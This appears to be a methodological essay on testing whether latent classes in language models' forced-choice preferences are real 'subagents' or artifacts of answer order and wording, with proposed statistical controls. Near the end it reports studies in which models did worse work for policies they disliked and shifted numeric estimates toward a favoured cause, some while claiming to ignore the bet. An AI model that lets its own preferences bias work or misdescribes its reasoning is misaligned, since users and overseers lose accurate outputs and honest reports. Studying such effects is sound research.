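Kieruj and Moors also tested whether extreme responding lasts from one questionnaire to another. From earlier surveys of the same panel, they picked 18 questions whose answers were only weakly related, and counted each person's extreme answers. This count correlated at between 0.37 and 0.49 with the style factor in their own experiment. That is good evidence of a lasting habit, since the questions and occasions were different. But even at 0.49, one measure accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other.

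*Validity of Three IRT Models for Measuring and Controlling Extreme and Midpoint Response Styles* also reports that past work found response styles to be stable over time and consistent across scales. However, Schoenmakers, Tijmstra and colleagues (2026) write in *How Extreme Is It Anyways?* that nobody had a clear estimate of how often extreme responding occurs across different scales and populations.

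Kieruj and Moors regard extreme responding as part of a person's character. Extreme responders more often belonged to a group who described themselves as sociable and intelligent and who valued strong opinions, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.35. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the personality questions also used rating scales and the analysis did not correct for response style. Someone who habitually ticks the top answer could end up in that group through habit alone. The link between extreme responding and age, with correlations of 0.09 to 0.26, does not have this problem.

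Researchers disagree about whether to correct for a lasting answering habit. Some remove it from the data before they compare countries. Van Rosmalen and colleagues describe two objections: the correction may also remove real differences of opinion, and acquiescence may be part of how people in a culture communicate rather than an error.

The two sides partly answer different questions. A habit of agreeing can be a real, lasting trait without being an opinion about immigration. A researcher who wants to measure that opinion should correct for the habit, but one who studies communication should not. The objection that correction removes real opinions is harder to answer for extreme responding, because a person with strong views on everything gives the same answers as a person with mild views who likes the ends of the scale. A style factor removes the strong views along with the habit.

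A researcher needs evidence from outside the scale to tell those two people apart. Morren interviewed members of the same four minorities about how they had chosen their answers, and found that response styles were related to how people handled questions they considered difficult. But Morren treated the explanations as justifications, because people may make up reasons on the spot.

### People and language models as respondents

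Response styles produce classes in surveys because people differ in their answering habits. A habit that a single language model learned in training is present in every call, so it can divide the calls into groups only by interacting with something that varies between them, such as the order of the options.

Because of this difference, the style factor misses any habit that everyone in the sample shares. Morren's factor measures how extreme a person's answers are relative to others in the sample, and shared habits go into the a terms. If a language model leans towards "no" in every call, a style factor will not detect the lean, even though every answer is biased. The researcher can find it only by reversing the questions.

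The direction of a bias is also uncertain. People tend to agree, but the English results in Braun's study leaned towards "no", so a correction that assumes the human direction could make the bias worse. Explanations based on tiredness or saving effort don't apply either, because a language model in a fresh call has answered no earlier questions.

The Dutch panel answered the same statements in January and February 2009 on two different answer scales, according to the data description by Moors and Vermunt (2009) in *Question format and response style behavior in attitude research*. The statements followed a questionnaire on religion and ethnicity in January and one on leisure in February. A person's answer could therefore change because of the new scale, the preceding topic, a memory of the first answer or a change of mind. With a language model, a researcher can present the same statement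 thousands of times in fresh calls, which carry no memory of earlier answers, and change only the scale.

Resetting a language model between questions has a drawback, because researchers need several linked answers to identify either style or content classes. One compromise between fresh calls and a shared conversation is to write several hundred random versions of the instructions and ask every question with each version, in separate calls. Answers from the same version share a prompt but cannot affect one another. Any classes of prompts that appear are reactions to the instructions, and the researcher has a record of how the instructions differed.

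### What carries over to choice data

Reversed questions and split ballots work better with language models than with people, because a researcher can put every version of a question to the same model and measure the effect of the format on each question separately. A person can give a fresh answer to only one version, so a split ballot has to compare different groups of people.

The two-way class model needs some changes. For choices between two options, a natural version gives each conversation a content class s and a style class r:

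log odds of A over B = gap_s + b_r × order

where order is 1 if A comes first and −1 if B does. Van Rosmalen and colleagues had to infer each man's style from his ratings, but the order of the options is on record. In the earlier example with a utility gap of 0.5 and a position bias of 1.5, a model with a single content class and a single b fits both orders exactly, so the two apparent preferences disappear. Latent style classes are then necessary only for habits that the researcher did not set, such as a lean that begins with the first answer.

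Random assignment also makes the independence assumption easier to justify. In a survey, people with certain opinions might also have certain habits, and multiplying u_r by v_s assumes, without testing, that the two are unrelated. If a researcher draws the answer order at random for each conversation, the order cannot depend on any preference the conversation starts with. Habits that develop during the conversation may still be related to preferences, since an early answer may influence both the habit and later choices.

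The assumption most likely to fail is that a habit works the same way for every question. Van Rosmalen and colleagues make this assumption in their model by keeping a_jr the same across questions. But Yin and colleagues found language models that favoured the first of two good options and the second of two poor ones. A single b for all pairs could not represent this reversal, and extra content classes could be fitted to it instead.

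Morren's model gives each question its own style weights. This makes it more flexible, but a style that can favour any option on any question can imitate any second set of preferences. Survey researchers avoid this by requiring each style to follow a recognisable pattern, such as a preference for both ends of the scale. With a language model, researchers can instead swap the order of the options. If the effect reverses, it comes from the order, even if its size varies from pair to pair.

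Moors's use of unrelated topics also works for language models, and it can be made stricter. Human surveys combine topics on which opinions are only weakly related, whereas a researcher can ask a model about moral dilemmas and isotope half-lives in the same conversation. If the model also chooses the first isotope more often in the conversations where it favours one side of the dilemmas, the class is probably a habit of answering. A factor shared across topics is not always a habit, because a subagent that cared about caution, for example, might influence choices about money, health and travel. An effect indicates a habit if it follows the position or the answer word when the content changes.

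In a forced choice, the closest equivalent to extreme responding is a low noise scale, which pushes choice rates towards 0% or 100%, just as an extreme style pushes ratings towards either end of a rating scale. It is not a direct counterpart, because "A" and "B" are not ends of a scale.

Tijmstra and Bolsinova (2025), in *Modeling Within- and Between-Person Differences in the Use of the Middle Category*, classify single answers instead of whole people. For each middle answer, they estimate the probability that it expresses a neutral position rather than an unwillingness to answer. This probability depends on both the person and the question. The same approach could help sort a language model's "equal" and "it depends" replies, with a prompt version in place of the person.

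Methods designed for human respondents need the fewest changes when a study compares many language models and treats each as one respondent, because the models can then differ in lasting habits as people do. But van Rosmalen and colleagues estimated 15 classes from the answers of 3,840 men. The language-model studies described so far tested at most a few dozen models, which is too few to estimate that many classes reliably.

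## Which controls must a class pass before it is called a subagent?

Before calling a latent class a subagent, a researcher has to show that the class is a stable feature of the language model's choices and not of how the questions were put, and that something inside the language model acts on the preferences the class seems to have. Six controls address the first requirement. Their order matters because the later ones use records and estimates from the earlier ones.

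| Step | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Draw the order, labels, template and temperature at random, and log them with every reply | Hidden links between these settings and the unit of membership | Habits present in every call, and leans that begin with an earlier answer |
| 2. Compare class membership with the log | Classes that consist of one order or one template | Classes caused by a wrong formula, which spread evenly over all settings |
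| 3. Add position and template effects for each pair before adding classes | Classes that these effects explain better | Uneven noise, and influences that nobody recorded |
| 4. Simulate one preference plus the measured effects, and refit the mixture | Improvements in fit no larger than the known artifacts produce | Artifacts that nobody measured |
| 5. Run a negative and a positive control | Artifacts that also affect factual questions, and methods too weak to find real classes | Artifacts peculiar to questions about values |
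| 6. Fit the classes again under unseen templates | Reactions to particular wordings | Habits that appear under every template |

### Randomising and recording

How to randomise depends on what is being sorted into classes. If each whole conversation is assigned to one class, the researcher should draw a new answer order, new labels and a new template for every question in it. Then no class can consist of conversations that always put option A first. The system prompt can't change within a conversation, so the researcher should randomise it across conversations. If the templates themselves are being sorted, the researcher can't randomise the template within each unit, and any classes found are probably reactions to wording.

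The log should contain the exact prompt, the answer order, the labels, the template, the temperature, any truncation of the sampling, the question's place in the conversation and the full reply. Refusals need the same details as choices, because otherwise nobody can check later whether one template suppressed answers that favoured one option.

Researchers can also randomise earlier answers. Armstrong wrote the first answer into the conversation, and the same method works as a control. The researcher supplies "A" as the first answer in a random half of the conversations and "B" in the rest. If class membership later follows the supplied answer, that answer produced the class.

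### Comparing the classes with the log

Suppose a researcher kept the order fixed within each conversation, collected 200 conversations of four answers in each order, and found two classes. The log gives this table:

| Order | Class 1 | Class 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| B first | 20 | 180 | 200 |

If order were unrelated to membership, each cell would contain about 100 conversations. Squaring each cell's difference from 100, dividing by 100 and adding the results gives a chi-squared statistic of 256. Chance alone produces a value above 4 less than one time in twenty. The order must have influenced membership, because the researcher drew it at random before the conversation started and membership can't have affected the draw.

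Sorting errors are enough to explain the 40 exceptions, without a real preference that resists the order. If a language model has no preference and picks the first option 80% of the time, its four answers will point to the wrong class by chance in about 10% of conversations (with ties assigned to either class at random). That makes 21 exceptions in each order, almost exactly the number in the table.

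A table with about 100 conversations in every cell would rule out only answer order as the source of the classes. The researcher needs the same comparison for every other logged setting, including the first answer.

This check works only if each class assignment covers more than one answer. It would be uninformative for the mixture that Chawla and colleagues fitted, which assigns each answer to a class separately. A study with that design can instead fit the mixture separately in each condition and check whether the same classes appear.

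### Position and wording before classes

The next step is to give one preference every chance to explain the data. For a pair A and B, the one-class model becomes

log odds of A over B = (u_A − u_B) + b_AB × order + t_AB

Here order is 1 if A comes first and −1 if B does, b_AB is the position effect for this pair, and t_AB is the current template's effect on it. For each pair, the template effects must average zero over all templates, because otherwise they could absorb any pattern, including real classes. This leaves classes to explain only the average log odds of each pair and any extra agreement among answers from the same conversation.

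With 50 options and four templates, this model has 1,225 position effects and 3,675 free template effects, too many to estimate separately from a modest data set. The usual solution is to assume the effects vary around a common average, estimate how widely they vary, and pull poorly measured ones towards the average. The same model can divide the utility gaps by the recorded temperature, and should give each template its own noise scale and each option its own amount of noise.

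An example shows why the effects should come before the classes. It uses the language model from the section on answer order, with a utility gap of 0.5 and a position bias of 1.5, and 400 conversations of four answers, half in each order. The table gives the average improvement in fit over a model with a single class and no position effect.

| Model | Free parameters | Improvement in nats |
|---|---|---|
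| Two classes, no position effect | 3 | 132 |
| One class with a position effect | 2 | 333 |

Adding a position effect improves the fit far more than adding a second class, and it takes fewer parameters. Once the model includes the position effect, a second class no longer improves the fit. A researcher who tried classes first might stop before testing for position, because an improvement of 132 nats for two extra parameters looks decisive by any criterion.

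### Simulating a single preference

Even with these effects in the model, a second class will usually improve the fit a little, and simulation is a better way to judge this gain than BIC. The researcher uses the one-class model, with all its measured effects, to generate, say, 1,000 artificial data sets with the same numbers of conversations, orders, templates and refusals as the real data. Fitting one class and two classes to each data set shows how much a second class improves the fit when there is only one preference.

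Suppose that in the example above, adding a second class to a model without position effects had given a gain of 140 nats on the real data. That gain would be ordinary if the simulation includes the measured position bias, because the simulated gains then average about 132 nats and mostly fall between 100 and 165. The same gain would seem like overwhelming evidence for a second class if the simulated answers were independent draws with no position bias, since a second class then seldom gains even 5 nats. A real gain of 200 nats would need another explanation, which could still be an artifact missing from the simulation.

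The researcher can also run this check without a formula, by shuffling the answers to each question among conversations with the same order, template and temperature. This keeps every winning rate the same but breaks up each conversation's set of answers. If adding a second class improves the fit as much on the shuffled data as on the real data, the class does not describe differences between conversations with the same settings. If the improvement is smaller on the shuffled data, something links the answers within a conversation, which could be a preference or the influence of one answer on the next.

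Narrow error bars can't replace this simulation. Chawla and colleagues report a 95% interval from 4.86 to 4.91 for DeepSeek-R1 14B's effective count on the Moral Machine, but the interval is calculated on the assumption that the mixture formula is correct, so it leaves out the largest source of uncertainty. The simulation can also be too strict, because if the data contain a real second class, the one-class model may absorb part of it as uneven noise, which makes the simulated gains too large.

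### Controls with a known answer

A simulation includes only the artifacts that someone thought to measure. A negative control can catch others because it tests the real language model, with the same templates and settings, on questions that have one true order, such as those about city populations or half-lives.

The comparison is fair only if the factual questions are about as hard for the language model as the value questions, because position and wording rarely change a confident answer. The researcher can choose facts whose winning rates are spread about as widely as those for the value questions. If the matched facts produce as many classes as the value questions do, the number of classes is no evidence of multiple values.

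A positive control tests whether the method can find two preferences when they exist. The researcher writes two rankings, tells the language model to follow one in half of the conversations and the other in the rest, and hides these instructions from the analyst. The language model may not follow the rankings as written. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) gave language models 24 profiles with different priorities, such as personal gain or the environment, and estimated preferences from their play in economic games. The estimates reflected the broad priorities, but the weights varied between language models and games. The researcher should therefore check, with the instructions visible, that choices differ between the two groups of conversations.

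The planted difference should also be about as large as the one the researcher hopes to find. If two classes are equally common, and one chooses A 80% of the time and the other 20%, BIC will on average prefer two classes after about seven conversations of four answers each, but it takes about 1,600 conversations if the rates are 60% and 40%.

In *AllotNet*, Nowak (2026) planted preferences in simulated people, not in a language model. AllotNet is a statistical model of how people decide who should receive humanitarian aid first. The true preferences behind real judgements are unknown, so before training Nowak defined a population of eight moral types, each with its own weights on seven ethical criteria, and generated about 98 million usable choices from it. The fitting procedure never had access to the types or their weights.

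The fitted model put the seven criteria in exactly the planted order. The adjusted Rand index between its classes and the planted types was 0.671, where 1 means the two groupings are identical and about 0 means they agree only by chance. Before training, Nowak also checked that good aid plans would score higher than bad ones in the simulated world, since otherwise a high score for the trained planner would have meant little. A planner with full knowledge achieved 1.39 times the welfare of an equal split.

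AllotNet is an incomplete guide to spurious classes. Nowak gave the model eight classes, the same number as the planted types, and none of the sixteen checks used a population with only one type. The model and the simulated people also follow the same linear formula, so the test could not show what happens when the formula is wrong. Nowak acknowledges this and adds that the recovery shows only that the planted contrasts were strong.

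A further problem is that the model assigned each session to a class using information about the participant, including the country, the time taken to answer and the share of questions skipped. Because the planted types differed in their answering habits as well as their values, some of the agreement may come from recognising hasty or reluctant respondents. Controls for spurious classes should prevent this confusion. A planted population for language-model research should assign habits independently of preferences, and one version should combine the same habits with a single preference.

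### Trying unseen templates

If the classes have survived so far, the researcher writes new templates and fits the mixture again from scratch. Two classes from one language model usually share much of their ranking, so matching old and new classes by correlating their scores makes replication look better than it is. If both classes put children above criminals, for example, almost any class from the old fit will correlate with almost any class from the new one. A stricter method is to subtract one class's scores from the other's in each fit and correlate the two lists of differences, since only these differences justify having two classes.

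At least one new template should reverse the question, for example by asking which of two people to save instead of which to sacrifice. The reversal changes the model's pick if it is choosing by preference, but not if it favours a position or a letter. Two classes that differ only in noise may well reappear under every wording, however, so the researcher still has to check whether their scores are proportional.

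### Persistence across tasks

A class that passes all six controls is a stable pattern in forced choices. A subagent must also have preferences that persist outside the questionnaire. Abels and colleagues compared 15 standard tests from behavioural economics with play in three games in which private gain conflicts with the common good. Preferences estimated from the tests did not consistently predict how language models played, but a model fitted to play in one game helped predict play in the others.

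Preferences can carry over between similar games and still fail to carry over from a questionnaire to a game. Each fitted model also includes habits, such as repeating the last move, so some of what carried over may be habit. To test latent classes in the same way, researchers would sort conversations into classes by their forced choices, continue each one with a different kind of task, and check whether the class predicts what the language model does there. If it doesn't, the class describes only how the language model answers forced choices.

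The weakened and strengthened outcomes of Ajayi and colleagues provide another test. If two subagents take turns at random in fixed proportions, and each becomes more likely to choose an outcome as the outcome improves, the language model as a whole must also become more likely to choose it, because the average of two rising curves rises. Yet for GPT-5.4 Mini, an outcome's winning rate fell somewhere along the series in 46% of comparisons, or in 26% when the model could reason first. Apart from small dips due to chance, coherent subagents could explain these falls only if the wording of an outcome also changed which of them decided.

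### Effects on action

A subagent should influence what the language model does as well as what it says it prefers. In two studies from 2026, language models had to carry out the tasks they chose. Wang and colleagues found stable preferences for some kinds of task, including preferences for leisure that the training objectives do not explain. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) asked language models how motivated they were to do various tasks and, in separate sessions, let them choose between two. When a model chose the same task both times, it had rated that task 12 points higher than the other on average. When it switched, the ratings did not differ significantly.

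These studies concern which task a language model takes on. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether a model's preferences affect how well it performs. They first asked seven language models to choose between outcomes, such as saving the lives of different numbers of people from various countries or adopting particular policies. Utilities fitted to the models' choices predicted 94% of held-out choices, so the preferences were coherent in the usual sense.

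The language models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated Chinese texts into English. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which entry in each pair was better without seeing the promised outcomes. They judged each pair in both orders. The table shows how often the entry written for a top-third outcome won, leaving out ties.

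| Comparison | All tasks | Essays | Grant abstracts | Incident reports | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred or dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% |
| Plea for maximum effort or none | 76.8% | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% |
| Harmful outcome or none | 40.5% | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% |

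The preferred outcomes made no reliable difference for any language model on any task. The 95% interval for the overall figure is 48.7% to 53.6%, which is compatible with a small effect but not with one as large as that of a plea for effort. Larger utility gaps didn't help in general, and letting the models reason first didn't help on the essays. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that a preference works as an incentive.

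Readers online objected that the models may have realised that no sponsor existed. The reply was that harmful outcomes lowered quality within the same kind of competition, and that the models' written reasoning rarely showed suspicion. This only partly answers the objection, because Zhou and Ackerman picked harmful outcomes that training had probably taught the models to avoid, and a model could react to a mention of bioweapons without believing the sponsor was real.

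Another objection was that the language models might already have been doing their best. The plea for effort shows they could produce work the judges preferred. But it also made the incident reports 66 words longer on average, and a language model can follow an instruction to be thorough without holding back effort the rest of the time. Training also rewards good work whatever the user's cause, so a language model could prefer some outcomes and still write equally well for all of them, as a conscientious translator might. The experiment had no human comparison group, so it is hard to say how large an effect to expect.

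In my reading of the evidence — no stronger claim is needed here — the result counts against preferences that act as general motives.

It is compatible with preferences that work in narrower ways. At the largest utility gaps, the preferred outcome did win significantly more often, but only for policies. The language models seem to have done worse work for policies they strongly disliked.

Other experiments found that values do change what language models produce. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked language models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. In a second version, a low estimate funded the good cause. Most models shifted their estimates towards whichever side helped the good cause. Claude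 models often revised their estimates until they fell on that side, while stating that they were ignoring the bet.

In that task, Betley and colleagues inferred the values from the same behaviour that the values were supposed to explain. Another of their tasks avoids this circularity. They asked language models to rate leisure activities and, in a separate context, to pick at random between two activities for a user. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models more often picked the activities they had rated higher. In an exploratory experiment, models also put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

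Both sets of results can be right. An estimate or a supposedly random pick brings about the favoured outcome directly, whereas an essay can do so only by being better than its rivals. A language model's preferences may therefore affect its answer when that answer settles the outcome, without making the model try harder when it writes an essay.

None of these experiments sorted conversations into latent classes. To test for subagents, a researcher could offer an outcome that one class prefers and the other dislikes in conversations of both classes. If the classes have separate preferences that guide action, the offer should shift behaviour in opposite directions. If it has the same effect in both classes, or no effect in either, the classes have no separate influence on that task.

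### Separate causes inside the network

Two classes could predict different actions and still come from one mechanism. Researchers can look for separate causes by changing the network's internal states while it runs. If there are two subagents, one change should weaken the first class's choices across many tasks without affecting the second's, and another change should do the reverse. Random changes of the same size serve as a control.

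If strengthening a single internal direction produces one class and weakening it produces the other, the two classes would be better described as two values of one setting. Such a setting can be general without containing any particular preference, as with Armstrong's direction, which carried the influence of an earlier answer across unrelated topics. Finding a separate cause for each class is not enough either, since a language model might also store its two population figures for Detroit in different places. Calling a class a subagent requires evidence of an internal cause that also produces consistent preferences and affects action.

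### Can the controls remove real values?

A language model might really be more cautious in a medical conversation than in a business one. If the researcher adds template effects before adding classes, those effects will absorb the difference, and the researcher may miss a real value.

This can happen with wording, which carries meaning, but not with answer order or labels, which the researcher draws at random. The correction keeps the template effects, so the researcher can still examine them for signs of a value, for example by writing each context in several paraphrases. The table gives invented utility gaps between a cautious and a bold option for two language models.

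| Language model and context | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | Paraphrase 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X, medical | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Model X, business | −0.9 | −1.1 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Model Y, medical | 1.2 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Model Y, business | −0.9 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Model X is cautious in medicine and bold in business however the researcher words the question, so its choices follow the context. Model Y's choices change as much between paraphrases of one context as Model X's do between contexts, and its averages across paraphrases are nearly equal in medicine and business. A researcher who used only the first paraphrase would have found the same contrast in both models.

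Even Model X's choices can be explained without two subagents. Someone who wants coffee in the morning and tea at night has one set of preferences, which covers both the drink and the time of day. Two subagents would be more plausible if identical medical prompts led to cautious answers in some conversations and bold ones in others, and if the answers within each conversation stayed cautious or bold across different tasks. Template effects could not explain that difference, because they are the same for every conversation that uses the template.
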